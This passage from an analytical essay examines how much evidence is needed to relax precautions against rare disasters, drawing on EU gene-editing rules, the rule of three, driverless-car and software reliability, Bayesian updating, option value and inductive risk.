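The defenders' best reply is that ordinary breeding can also produce harmful traits, and the GMO rules have never required breeders to test for them. A drought-resistant plant, for example, might become invasive whichever method produced it. ANSES itself recognised in *Plants derived from new genomic techniques* (2023) that the EU chose in 2001 not to require proof of safety for conventional plants. It would then be more consistent to check all new plants for risky traits than to single out gene-edited ones.

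The regulation partly reflects this reasoning. It excludes herbicide-tolerant plants because growing them badly can lead to resistant weeds or heavier spraying, and it states that this can happen whatever the breeding method. If two plants with equivalent DNA can share a dangerous trait, their equivalence does not establish that either is safe.

The exemption is well supported for a plant with one or two edits that copy mutations already found in crops, but less so for a plant with dozens of chosen changes that no breeder has combined before. EFSA found no new hazards from the technique, which is useful evidence but does not show that every plant within the limits is harmless. Considering a plant's characteristics as well as its DNA, as ANSES suggested, would have dealt with this better than a lower limit on the number of changes.

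#### Where the law stands

The Council of the European Union, which represents national governments, reports that it backed the text in April 2026, with six countries voting against and three abstaining. Parliament approved it on 17 June. The regulation entered into force on 16 July 2026, but gene-edited plants remain under the old GMO law until it starts to apply on 17 July 2028. The European Commission is still preparing the detailed rules.

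Slovakia and a group led by German organic breeders have challenged the regulation in the EU courts. GMWatch's *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules* reported that the cases became public on 23 September. The campaign site's *Lawsuit filed with European Court of Justice against new genetic engineering regulation* lists the breeders' arguments, including that the science of equivalence is wrong and that nobody can take the plants back once they have spread. Their lawyer, Gerd Winter, conceded that they may struggle to get the court to hear the case.

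### Standards, tests and reversibility

| Case | Did officials set a standard beforehand? | Could the test have failed? | Can officials reverse the step? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twin-engine airliners | Yes, engine-hours and shutdown rates | Yes, an unreliable engine would have had too many shutdowns | Yes, by returning a type of plane to shorter routes |
| Apollo quarantine | For each crew, a waiting period; ending the programme was a judgement | Yes, but mainly for organisms that grew easily or caused illness quickly | For later missions, but not for anything that had escaped |
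| Gene-edited crops | Yes, limits on genetic changes | Yes, but usually for having the wrong changes, not for causing harm | The law can change, but plants may already have spread |

The EU standard is as explicit as the FAA's and easier to apply. But an engine shutdown is one step away from the accident the FAA fears, whereas the number of mutations in a plant may have little to do with whether it invades a meadow or poisons insects. A precise standard set in advance is useful only to the extent that what it measures is linked to the harm.

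The EU also makes little use of experience. Developers must obtain category 1 status before running field trials in the EU, and the criteria do not depend on the trials' results. The Commission can amend the criteria itself if new science changes what is known about what nature or breeding can produce, but evidence that a category 1 plant did harm would not on its own allow it to do so. The first full evaluation of effects on health and the environment is due between five and ten years after the first plant is approved.

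Authorities can still use emergency powers in food, seed and environmental law, and seeds must carry an "NGT-1" label with an identification number. These measures should help authorities withdraw a crop whose seed farmers buy each year, but they would help much less with a wild grass or a tree that had begun to spread on its own. For those plants, the EU could have required field trials under the old rules and granted the exemption only if the results were good.

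## How much does a record without accidents prove?

The FAA could judge twin-engine planes by counting engine shutdowns, because engines sometimes stop. Most feared disasters have never happened, so people who want to relax a precaution point to the years without one. That record is some evidence of safety, but its strength depends on how many chances the disaster had to happen and whether anyone would have noticed.

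### The rule of three

Suppose a surgeon has done 300 operations of one kind without a death. The operation might be perfectly safe, or the surgeon might have been lucky. Statisticians ask how high the true death rate could be before 300 operations without a death would be implausible.

Let p be the chance of failure in each trial and n the number of trials, and assume that the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures is then (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians take as the upper bound the value of p that would make a clean record only 5 percent likely:

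(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. So n × p is about 3, and p is about 3/n.

This is the rule of three. It lets the surgeon rule out a death rate above about 1 percent. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to doctors for any n above 30.

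The bound is easy to misuse because it is a worst case rather than an estimate. Suppose an old operation kills 2 percent of patients and a new one has killed none of the first 100. The bound for the new operation is 3 percent, but that is no reason to think it more dangerous than the old one. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* criticises comparisons that mix estimates and upper bounds in this way. It also points out that multiplying several upper bounds gives a more pessimistic result than the 5 percent standard requires.

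Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND Corporation report, made the same calculation for driverless cars. In the United States, 1.09 people die for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95 percent confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a company would need 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring the death rate to within 20 percent would take 8.8 billion miles and about 96 deaths.

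Fleets have since grown much larger. Waymo's taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human at the wheel by the end of June 2026. That is almost RAND's 275 million miles, which would be enough only if nobody died. A single death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles.

Common harms are much easier to measure. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study of about 50 million miles, in which Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06. Over that distance, Waymo's cars had about 64 crashes and human drivers would have had about 200, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

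Evidence about rare catastrophes often accumulates only one year at a time. Twenty years without a disaster rule out only a risk above about 14 percent a year. Ruling out a risk of 1 percent a year would take 300 years without a disaster, and ruling out a risk of one in 10,000 would take 30,000. Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest estimate of the risk of a laboratory-made flu pandemic was 0.01 percent per laboratory per year. The 14 laboratories doing such work would have to operate for more than 2,000 years without causing a pandemic to rule out that risk.

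Even with cars, miles count as separate trials only if the cars fail independently. Kalra and Paddock mentioned cyberattacks as a new cause of crashes, and one attack could disable a whole fleet. A fleet that drives 275 million miles in a year provides only one year of evidence about that danger.

### Why testing alone cannot establish very low failure rates

Aviation engineers usually aimed for flight-control software to have less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) considered this target reasonable because, at that rate, 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10 percent chance of one such failure. But by the rule of three, showing with 95 percent confidence that software meets the target would take 3 billion hours of operation without a catastrophic failure,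 or more than 340,000 years.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, examines ways to shorten testing, including running many copies of a system at once. In their example, the system is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. At that rate, a single copy would run for an average of about 1.1 million years before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years.

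Another shortcut is to fix each bug as it appears and predict later reliability from the improvement so far. The bugs that cause the most failures show up first, so each further improvement takes longer. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli analysed, the chance of failure per input was 98 percent after the first fix and under 0.1 percent after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes to meet the target, and the last bug would take about 340,000 years to appear. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from a command-and-control system, nearly 12 times as much testing increased the average time between failures less than fourfold.

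A third approach is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority result. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and they fail independently, two of them will fail together about three times in 10 billion hours. But testing cannot confirm that they fail independently. If joint failures actually happened once in 10 million hours, a 100-year test would still have about a 92 percent chance of showing none, and engineers who then assumed independence would underestimate the risk by a factor of more than 300.

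The worry about shared failures is realistic. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explained that some inputs are harder than others, so different teams tend to get the same ones wrong.

Some systems are easier to test. Ashmore (2014) argued in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one worthwhile case, though probably not in all. By Butler and Finelli's own formula, if a program handles one input a day and engineers can test each input in a tenth of a second, they could expect to find a one-in-a-billion fault in about 16 months.

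Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) and agreed that faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible. The doubt is then whether the simulation is realistic and whether the test can detect a wrong answer. They also complained that people quoted them as having set a fixed numerical limit for all software, which they had never done.

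Regulators have sometimes approved a system without full evidence that it was safe. According to *Design for Validation*, Britain's aviation authority certified the Airbus A320 although the authority's head of avionics admitted that it could not fully verify the software. Under the British nuclear industry's more careful guidelines, engineers were to assume that safety software would fail at least once in every 10,000 times it was needed, however good it looked. A plant that had to be safer than that needed another safeguard as well.

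### How far should a clean record change a belief?

The rule of three leaves out what people knew before the trials began, but we can include that knowledge by using Bayes' theorem, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a technology is dangerous, meaning that it causes a disaster with a probability of 1 percent each year. Otherwise it is harmless. Twenty years then pass without a disaster. If the technology is harmless, this was certain to happen. If it is dangerous, the chance of 20 clean years was 0.99²⁰, or 82 percent. The new belief that it is dangerous is

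(0.20 × 0.82) / (0.20 × 0.82 + 0.80 × 1) = 0.17

So 20 years without an accident have lowered the belief only from 20 percent to 17 percent. If the suspected rate had been 10 percent a year, the chance of 20 such years would have been 12 percent, and the belief would have fallen to about 3 percent.

| Suspected chance of disaster per year | Chance of 20 clean years if the suspicion is right | Belief that the technology is dangerous, starting from 20% | Overall risk in the next year, before and after the clean record |
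|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% | 19.7% | 0.02%, still about 0.02% |
| 1% | 82% | 17% | 0.2%, then 0.17% |
| 10% | 12% | 3% | 2%, then 0.3% |
| 30% | 0.08% | 0.02% | 6%, then 0.006% |

A record without accidents is informative only if the danger would have become apparent in that time. It should have largely changed the minds of people who expected disaster within a few years, but it should barely change the views of people who feared a rare one. Someone who suspects that the risk is 1 percent a year would need to see about 210 years without an accident before the probability they assign to that risk fell to 3 percent.

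The last column also shows that a danger can add to the risk even when it probably doesn't exist. After 20 years without an accident, the 10 percent danger is very unlikely to be real, but it still adds more to next year's risk than the 1 percent danger does.

One objection is that the starting figure of 20 percent is arbitrary. Littlewood and Strigini started from a form of complete ignorance about the failure rate. After a period without failure, their formula gives an even chance of another failure-free period of the same length. Twenty clean years would therefore give a 50 percent chance of 20 more, but only a 9 percent chance of another 200.

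That is too pessimistic for many technologies, because it rules out the possibility that the feared failure cannot happen. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* adds that different ways of representing ignorance can lead to conflicting advice. It recommends basing the starting belief on all the available information, even if a deliberately cautious figure seems safer. When there have been no accidents, much of that information has to come from other kinds of evidence.

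### When a clean record misleads

All these calculations assume that every failure would appear in the record. If only a fraction d would appear, the upper bound rises from 3/n to 3/(n × d). For example, if only one failure in ten would appear, 1,000 trials with no recorded failure give the same bound as 100 trials with complete recording.

This happens when people collect the record while the precaution is still in place. Google's early self-driving cars almost always carried trained operators who could take the wheel. If operators prevent nine out of ten fatal crashes, 275 million miles without a death show only that the cars alone would cause fewer than about 11 deaths per 100 million miles, a limit ten times the human rate. Developers partly solved this problem by working out what the car would have done if nobody had intervened. Waymo's 271.3 million miles don't have this problem, because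 those cars had no driver.

The record may also come from use on a smaller scale or in milder conditions than the planned use. If a product harms one user in a million, a trial with 10,000 users has a 99 percent chance of harming no one, but sales to 100 million people will harm about 100 of them. A larger trial would solve that problem, but it would not make up for test conditions that were easier than the planned ones. Quartz (2026) notes that Waymo's cars drive only on city roads that the company has mapped in advance, so their record is much weaker evidence about unmapped country roads. Littlewood and Strigini observed that the same operating system can be reliable at one site and unreliable at another, and they knew of no way to convert results from one setting to the other.

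A change to the technology can also make its old record less relevant. A software fix may introduce a worse fault than the one it removes, and Littlewood and Strigini saw no way to regain confidence except by running the new version for a long time.

American rules let a manufacturer sell up to 2,500 vehicles a year that do not meet the usual safety standards if it shows that they are equally safe. Developers of autonomous vehicles wanted the cap raised to as many as 100,000. Kalra (2017), in *Challenges and Approaches to Realizing Autonomous Vehicle Safety and Mobility Benefits*, proposed starting with a smaller number and raising it once the cars had proved safe on the road, to avoid relying too much on a small trial. This would work well for ordinary crashes, since 2,500 cars driven as much as RAND assumed would cover 275 million miles in about six months. It would be less useful against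 a rare attack on the whole fleet.

A record can stay clean for a long time when the harm takes years to appear. vCJD, for example, develops so slowly that one healthy year is little evidence of safety. If the 3,286 patients who received British plasma medicines in the first year were all still well a year later, the rule of three would put an upper limit of about one in 1,100 on the risk of vCJD appearing within a year, not on the risk of ever developing it. Investigators should count only patients treated long enough ago for the disease to have appeared.

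Some harms are never recorded. Kalra and Paddock cite 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles for human drivers but think the true number may be about 382. The unreported crashes make human drivers look safer than they are, which could delay a safer replacement.

### The anthropic shadow

A disaster that killed everyone would leave nobody to record it. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) that this makes people underestimate the risk of extinction when they judge it by past events. They were thinking mainly of natural disasters such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes.

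A simplified version of their argument uses 1,000 planets. Over some long period, each has a 50 percent chance of a huge asteroid impact, and intelligent life survives or later appears on only a tenth of the planets that are hit. Observers therefore exist on 500 planets without an impact and 50 with one. Only 9 percent of these planets were hit, although the true rate was 50 percent. If no life could survive an impact, no observer would find one in their planet's past, however common impacts were. The "shadow" is the part of history that nobody could be alive to see.

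The philosopher Teruji Thomas argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) that people's inability to observe a catastrophe that kills them does not bias their risk estimates in the way survivorship bias would. Their survival is still evidence of lower danger, because it was less likely if the danger was high. A well-known example is a prisoner who faces a firing squad and finds that every marksman has missed. The prisoner could never have observed being dead, but still has good reason to suspect that the marksmen missed on purpose.

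The same reasoning applies to the planets. Suppose the inhabitants of one planet do not know whether the impact rate is 10 percent or 50 percent. A planet has a 90 percent chance of escaping an impact at the lower rate and a 50 percent chance at the higher one. How deadly impacts are does not change these chances, so it does not change how strongly a past without impacts favours the lower rate.

Now suppose a technology is either safe or has a 10 percent chance each year of killing everyone. After 20 years, people who count their survival as evidence should lower their probability that it is dangerous from 20 percent to 3 percent, as before. The probability should stay at 20 percent for people who treat their survival as guaranteed, because they could not have observed anything else.

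People's survival is some evidence about the risk of extinction, because an extinction would have left no people and no record. A dangerous technology can still leave living people with a clean record if that record was collected under a precaution or before a slow disease had appeared.

Thomas's reply is convincing for new technologies. People who were alive before a technology arrived could have calculated their chances of surviving it, and surviving gives them no reason to discard that calculation. The question is harder for asteroids that fell before humans existed, because philosophers disagree about whether people can treat their own existence as evidence. But even if Thomas is right about both, a clean record is weak evidence against a rare extinction. At a risk of 1 percent a year, the belief still falls only to 17 percent.

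### Near misses, worst-case tests and mechanisms

Other evidence can lower the same belief much faster. How far it should do so depends on how likely the evidence would be to look this reassuring if the danger were real. The figures below all start from a 20 percent belief that there is a danger of 1 percent a year. The figures for near misses, tests and mechanisms are illustrative assumptions.

| Evidence | Chance of it looking this good if the danger is real | Belief afterwards | Main weakness |
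|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years without a disaster | 82% | 17% | Rare dangers seldom show themselves |
| 20 years without a near miss, if one in ten near misses becomes a disaster | 12% | 3% | People may not report near misses, and the ratio is often a guess |
| A worst-case test that would detect the danger nine times out of ten | 10% | 2.4% | The real worst case may be something nobody tried |
| A mechanism that explains why the harm cannot happen | 5% | 1.2% | The explanation may depend on a false assumption |

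Near misses, such as the engine shutdowns that the FAA counts, are useful evidence only if they usually come before disasters and people report them reliably. A laboratory with many reports may just have honest staff. After an accident, investigators tend to find earlier near misses that look like warnings, so they need to check how often similar events happened without an accident.

A worst-case test deliberately creates the conditions most likely to cause harm, so it can provide evidence sooner than waiting for an accident. The polyoma researchers, for example, gave a tumour virus its best chance of infecting mice through bacteria. If a technology is suspected of a 1 percent yearly risk of an accident, about 230 years without one would provide as much evidence of safety as passing a test that detects the danger nine times out of ten.

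Littlewood and Strigini explain why stress tests work better for physical structures than for software. A beam that holds twice its normal load will almost certainly hold the normal one. But software can pass a very heavy test and then fail on an ordinary-looking combination of inputs, because a small change in the input can completely change what the program does. They considered stress tests more useful for finding bugs in software than for measuring its reliability.

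A well-understood mechanism can be the strongest evidence because it covers cases that nobody has tested. The broken loop of polyoma DNA was one such mechanism. But an argument based on a mechanism is only as reliable as its assumptions. Even a mathematical proof about a program applies to a description of the program and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. A cautious engineer can estimate the chance that an assumption is false and count every such case as a failure. If that chance is one in 1,000, the engineer cannot use the argument to claim a risk lower than one in 1,000.

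For rare disasters, the best evidence is usually an explanation of why the technology should be safe that experimenters have tried hard to disprove. Worst-case tests come next, then near misses, and finally a clean record. But a clean record is better evidence than a theory when failures are obvious and there have been many chances to see them, as with millions of safe flights using the same type of engine.

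### Combining different kinds of evidence

When two pieces of evidence are independent, the chance that both miss a real danger is the product of their separate chances of missing it. If two independent worst-case tests each miss the danger one time in ten, both miss it one time in 100, and passing both lowers a 20 percent belief that the danger is real to about 0.25 percent.

Tests often share a weakness, though. Suppose both use the same kind of animal, and there is a 5 percent chance that this animal is immune to something that would kill people. Each test still misses the danger 10 percent of the time, but both miss it together about 5.3 percent of the time. Passing both therefore lowers the belief in the danger only to 1.3 percent. More tests in the same animal could never lower it below about 1.2 percent, but one good test in a different species might.

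Quarantine and antiviral drugs, two safeguards in Fouchier's estimate for flu laboratories, shared a weakness and so were not fully independent. The survival tests on E. coli K-12 and the discovery of introns were largely independent lines of evidence.

Sometimes independent sources of evidence are each too weak to help much. A company may argue that its new system is safe because its methods have always worked and the system has passed a long test. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that, with no prior knowledge of the success rate, n successes in n projects give an expected chance of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that the next will succeed. After ten successes in ten projects, there is still an 8 percent chance that the new system misses its target. A long test without failures would raise confidence further, but they did not expect the track record and the test together to come close to proving a failure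 rate of one in a billion hours.

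## How strong must the evidence be when the possible harm is very large?

Even good evidence of safety usually leaves some doubt. How much doubt is acceptable depends on how much people would lose if the danger were real and what they would gain by taking the risk.

### The expected-loss threshold

The simplest rule compares two yearly amounts. Let B be the benefit people get each year from relaxing a precaution, L the loss if the disaster happens, and p the probability of disaster that relaxing adds each year. People should relax the precaution when

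p × L < B

or, put another way, when p is less than B/L. This applies the usual rule for choosing under risk, which Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, explained with a skater on a frozen lake. The skater multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability, adds up the results for each choice and picks the larger total. If skating is as good as a soaking is bad, and the ice is four times as likely to hold as to break, the skater should try it.

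If the yearly benefit is 1 and the loss is 10,000, in lives or any other unit, the added probability of the loss must stay below 1 in 10,000 a year. By the rule of three, showing this from a clean record alone would take about 30,000 years of exposure. A thousand independent sites could build up that exposure in 30 years, but the benefit and the loss would then have to be counted per site.

The rule uses a best estimate of the probability rather than an upper bound, so people who already have other evidence need less additional evidence. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the danger is real, and that if real it has a 1 percent probability each year. Their estimate of the added probability is 0.2 percent a year, which is 20 times the threshold. To meet the threshold, they would have to lower the 20 percent to below 1 percent. The table uses the same illustrative strengths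 of evidence as before.

| Evidence | Belief in the danger afterwards | Added probability per year | Below 1 in 10,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years without a disaster | 17% | 1 in 590 | No |
| 320 years without a disaster | 1% | 1 in 10,000 | Just |
| One worst-case test that detects the danger nine times out of ten | 2.4% | 1 in 4,100 | No |
| A mechanism that explains why the harm cannot happen | 1.2% | 1 in 8,100 | No |
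| Two such tests, if independent | 0.25% | 1 in 40,000 | Yes |
| One such test and the mechanism, if independent | 0.12% | 1 in 80,000 | Yes |

When the possible harm is this large, no single piece of evidence in the table is enough, except a track record longer than most institutions last. Two strong pieces are enough if they have different weaknesses. Two tests in the same kind of animal would not be enough, because they would share the same weaknesses.

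People can also reduce the possible loss instead of its probability. If they relax the precaution in a way that caps the loss at 100, the threshold rises to 1 in 100 for the same benefit, and evidence that is much more ordinary can meet it.

### Option value

The rule treats a small chance of a huge loss as equivalent to a certain loss equal to its average, but most people do not. Sunstein (2003) notes in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* that most people would rather lose $20 for certain than face a 1 percent chance of losing $1,980, although the gamble costs only $19.80 on average. A society that shares this preference could reasonably set its threshold somewhat below B/L.

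The rule also treats the decision as final, with no chance to learn more first. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and Henry's *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets* (1974) changed that calculation for choices that nobody can undo. The standard example, as in the OECD's *Quasi-option value*, is a forest that a government could clear for farming. If the government waits, it may learn how valuable the forest's species are, and it can still clear the land later. Once it clears the forest, it can no longer choose to preserve it. The value of keeping that choice open is called option value. Because waiting has this value, clearing now must be better than waiting, which is a harder test than being better than preserving the forest for ever.

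If ending a precaution could cause permanent harm, as with a modified wild grass that spreads on its own, restoring the precaution later would not undo that harm. Keeping the precaution leaves the choice open, but this has option value only if somebody is learning about the risk in the meantime. The OECD points out that delay gains nothing if people cannot resolve their ignorance.

### When a limited trial is the best choice

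A small example shows how much learning can matter. Suppose that using a technology without the precaution brings a benefit of 100 in each of two periods. There is a 10 percent chance that the technology is dangerous, in which case the first period of use without the precaution also causes a permanent loss of 1,500.

- If people end the precaution now, they can expect 200 − 0.10 × 1,500 = 50.
- If they keep it for both periods, they get 0.
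- If they first run a trial at a tenth of full scale, they gain 10 and risk a tenth of the loss, which costs 15 on average. If the trial reveals whether the technology is dangerous, they have a 90 percent chance of going on to full use and gaining another 100. The total is 10 − 15 + 90 = 85.

Under the simple rule, people should end the precaution, because they can expect 50 from ending it and 0 from keeping it. The trial is better than either because they can stop if it reveals the danger. The value of information is how much more people can expect with it than from their best choice without it. If laboratory research could give the same answer during the first period without exposing anyone, people could expect 90 instead of 50, so the research would be worth up to 40. The trial is the better choice only if research cannot reveal the danger or costs more than 5.

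A trial must also be likely to detect the danger if it exists. If this trial missed it one time in four, its value would be 50, no more than that of ending the precaution at once.

The example also assumes that a small trial can do only a small amount of harm. But a dangerous virus might do the full 1,500 of damage if it escaped and none if it didn't. If a trial a tenth as large had a tenth of the chance of releasing the virus, it would miss the danger nine times out of ten. After a clean result there would still be a 9 percent chance that the virus was dangerous, which is too high to justify full use for the one remaining period. People would keep the precaution whatever the trial showed, so the 5 spent on it would be wasted. Trials work well for harms that grow with use, such as car crashes or drug side effects, and badly for harms that can spread from a single accident.

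### Does the prospect of learning always favour caution?

Later economists found that expecting to learn more can also be a reason to take more risk now. In *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) studied a product whose damage builds up with total use, as with many pollutants. They asked whether people should use less of it today if they expect scientists to find out how harmful it is.

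Better knowledge has two opposite effects. It lets people adjust their use later, so they will be better off on average and can afford to worry less now. But because they will respond to whatever scientists find, their future exposure becomes more variable, which is a reason to hold back today. The balance depends on people's preferences, described by a function v that gives the satisfaction they get from each level of consumption:

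- Risk aversion, A = −v″/v′, measures how much they dislike risk.
- Prudence, P = −v‴/v″, measures how strongly an uncertain future makes them save.

Gollier and colleagues proved that the prospect of learning justifies using less today only if absolute prudence (P) is more than twice absolute risk aversion (A). For a common family of utility functions, this requires relative risk aversion (A multiplied by consumption) to be below 1. At exactly 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same satisfaction. Published estimates of relative risk aversion range from 0.1 to 100, so nobody can say with confidence whether the prospect of learning justifies using less or more today.

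Irreversibility is a separate reason for caution. In one simulation, with relative risk aversion of 0.5, better information cut today's use from 10 units to 4. Use fell below 2 when people also could not remove the pollutant later. With relative risk aversion of 2, the two effects worked against each other, and better information sometimes raised today's use.

Economists still disagree about how much weight to give irreversibility. Gollier and Treich, in *Option Value and Precaution*, conclude that irreversibility provides a weak economic basis for precaution once other effects are considered. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* argues that the effect holds more widely than economists generally recognise, though it fails when people are very unwilling to shift consumption from one period to another. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that some of the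 original results need changing when people can choose any level of development, rather than only whether to develop.

Option value is a good reason to keep a precaution when relaxing it could do permanent harm, keeping it does little permanent harm, and research is under way. Otherwise it is a much weaker reason. Option value may also be fairly small. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which it justified some extra conservation but mattered less than ordinary questions, such as how to value the forests' benefits to the rest of the world.

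### Inductive risk

Philosophers have discussed this threshold as a question of when a scientist should accept a claim as true. Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that no evidence makes a scientific hypothesis certain. A scientist who accepts one has therefore decided that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People should want much better evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

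In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), Douglas extended the argument to decisions that scientists make long before they reach a conclusion. Her main example is a study published in 1978, in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical fed rats dioxin, an industrial pollutant, for two years and looked for liver tumours. Pathologists re-examined the study's slides for the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1980 and at the paper industry's request in 1990, and each group counted a different number of tumours. The seven pathologists in the 1990 review disagreed about how to classify some slides and decided by majority vote. Maine then relaxed its dioxin rule based on the new count.

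Regulators may relax a rule too early if a pathologist calls every borderline growth harmless and misses some cancers, or keep it too long if the pathologist calls them all cancers and makes dioxin look worse than it is. Hiding which rats had received dioxin would normally prevent bias, but the pathologists could recognize the rats given the two higher doses by their visibly damaged livers.

The lowest dose caused no detectable increase in tumours, but there were only 50 rats at each dose, too few to detect one extra cancer per 100 animals. American regulators wanted the lifetime risk from some cancer-causing chemicals to be below one in a million. Even if untreated rats never had tumours, showing directly that the risk was that low would take 3 million tumour-free rats. At the price Douglas gives, $3 million for a study of 200 rats, that many rats would cost $45 billion. Regulators therefore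 have to rely on a theory of how the chemical causes cancer, in particular whether there is a dose below which it does nothing. Toxicologists disagreed about whether dioxin has such a dose.

### Should scientists only report probabilities?

Jeffrey thought, contrary to Rudner, that scientists should report how probable a hypothesis is rather than accept or reject it. Suppose a laboratory tests a sample of polio vaccine and finds no live virus. The evidence might be good enough for vaccinating pet monkeys but not children. A scientist who accepts or rejects the claim that the vaccine is safe will therefore mislead either the vet or the doctor. If the scientist gives them the probability instead, each can decide whether to use the vaccine.

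Rudner had already argued that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted the hypothesis that it is the right one, so the same problem arises. Jeffrey replied that scientists don't need to accept that hypothesis either, though he admitted that the objection was serious and that his own view had "great difficulties". One was that nobody had a satisfactory theory of how to calculate such probabilities from evidence.

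The dioxin slides are a more practical problem for Jeffrey. An official who receives a single probability cannot see how the pathologists treated borderline cases or adjust for it. But scientists can often solve this without deciding how cautious society should be. The pathologists could have reported two tumour counts, one with the borderline growths and one without. If Maine would have relaxed its rule under both counts, the dispute would not have mattered. If it would have relaxed the rule under only one, officials would have known that their decision depended on how the borderline growths were classified.

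For decisions about precautions, Jeffrey's division of labour is mostly right. Scientists should estimate the probability and show how their estimate depends on their own judgement calls, and people accountable to the public should decide what loss is acceptable. Rudner is still right that somebody has to make that value judgement. A scientific committee that only declares something "safe" has decided what loss is acceptable without saying so.

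### The case against a very high standard

A precaution can kill people too. Sunstein's example is slow drug approval, which protects patients from badly tested drugs but keeps good ones from people who need them. A ban on nuclear power may lead a country to burn more coal. When the US government considered a stricter limit on arsenic in drinking water, estimates of the lives it would save ranged from about five to more than a hundred a year. The head of the Environmental Protection Agency worried that the cost would force some water companies to close, and that their customers would dig private wells with even more arsenic in the water.

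Sunstein concludes that the strong version of the precautionary principle, under which any possible risk to health or the environment calls for regulation, rules out every course of action, including doing nothing. People think it gives clear advice only because they overlook some of the risks. He doesn't object to weaker versions, and he suggests matching the response to the evidence. Weak evidence of harm might justify research, somewhat stronger evidence a public warning, and still stronger evidence a restriction. The same steps could be taken in reverse, with warnings and monitoring replacing a ban as the evidence of danger weakens.

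His argument defeats a principle that counts only the risks of new technology, but not the expected-loss rule, which counts the harm a precaution does as part of the benefit of relaxing it. For example, if B and L are measured in lives, a precaution might have a B of 1 and a threshold of 1 in 10,000. If the precaution also causes one death a year, the benefit of relaxing it doubles to 2 and the threshold doubles to 2 in 10,000. People who make this argument need evidence for the precaution's risk as well as the technology's, because it is as easy to imagine a cure that a restriction might delay as a disaster that it might prevent.

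Delay can also do irreversible harm, as when a patient dies while regulators wait for more data on a drug that could have helped. Gollier and colleagues cite work that makes a similar point about spending on pollution control, since a company cannot simply recover the money it spent on equipment if the damage turns out to be small. The OECD notes that climate policy involves both kinds of irreversibility, because nobody can recover the cost of acting too early or quickly undo the warming caused by acting too late. When both choices are partly irreversible, option value does not automatically favour the precaution.

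If officials demand evidence that no one could provide, such as a 30,000-year record or proof that no harm is possible, they also in effect make a provisional restriction permanent. They may be right to do so, but they should then defend it as a permanent ban and count its drawbacks over the whole period, because people accept a restriction more readily when they assume it will end.

### When the feared loss is extinction

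Suppose that relaxing a precaution would save 1,000 lives a year but might cause human extinction. With about 8 billion people alive, the added probability of extinction would have to stay below 1 in 8 million a year for the expected deaths to be fewer than the lives saved. Showing that with a clean record alone would take 24 million years. Counting the future generations who would never be born lowers the threshold further.

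The argument for delay is strongest when nobody could learn from the mistake or repair it. Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists were, before they set off the first atomic bomb, that it would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction. Records of earlier explosions could not have settled this, so the scientists had to rely on physics and decide how far to trust their own calculations.

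But some people treat extinction as an infinite loss. The rule would then forbid relaxing the precaution at any probability of extinction above zero, and no evidence can bring a probability to exactly zero. Keeping the precaution might also carry some chance of extinction, for example by delaying a defence against an asteroid or a pandemic. If so, both choices have an infinite expected loss, and comparing those losses gives no reason to prefer either choice, which is Sunstein's objection in its most extreme form.

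A better approach is to compare the risk of extinction that relaxing a precaution adds with the risk of extinction that it removes. If relaxing the precaution adds a risk of 1 in a million but removes a risk of 1 in 500,000, people are safer without the precaution, however large the loss. Whoever relies on the 1 in 500,000 figure has to support it.

Relaxing the precaution is much harder to justify when experts disagree about the probability of harm, because with a loss this large, the most pessimistic credible estimate largely determines the decision. Suppose one expert puts the yearly risk at 1 in 1,000 and another at 1 in a billion. Someone who gives the first expert only a 1 percent chance of being right should still put the overall risk at about 1 in 100,000, which is 80 times the threshold of 1 in 8 million. To relax the precaution, they would have to put that chance below 1 in 8,000.

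Giving more weight to larger possible harms favours caution, but it also means that anyone could block a technology by naming an alarming number. The number therefore needs support that others can check. Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate of the risk from flu laboratories met that condition, because Fouchier could dispute each part of it.

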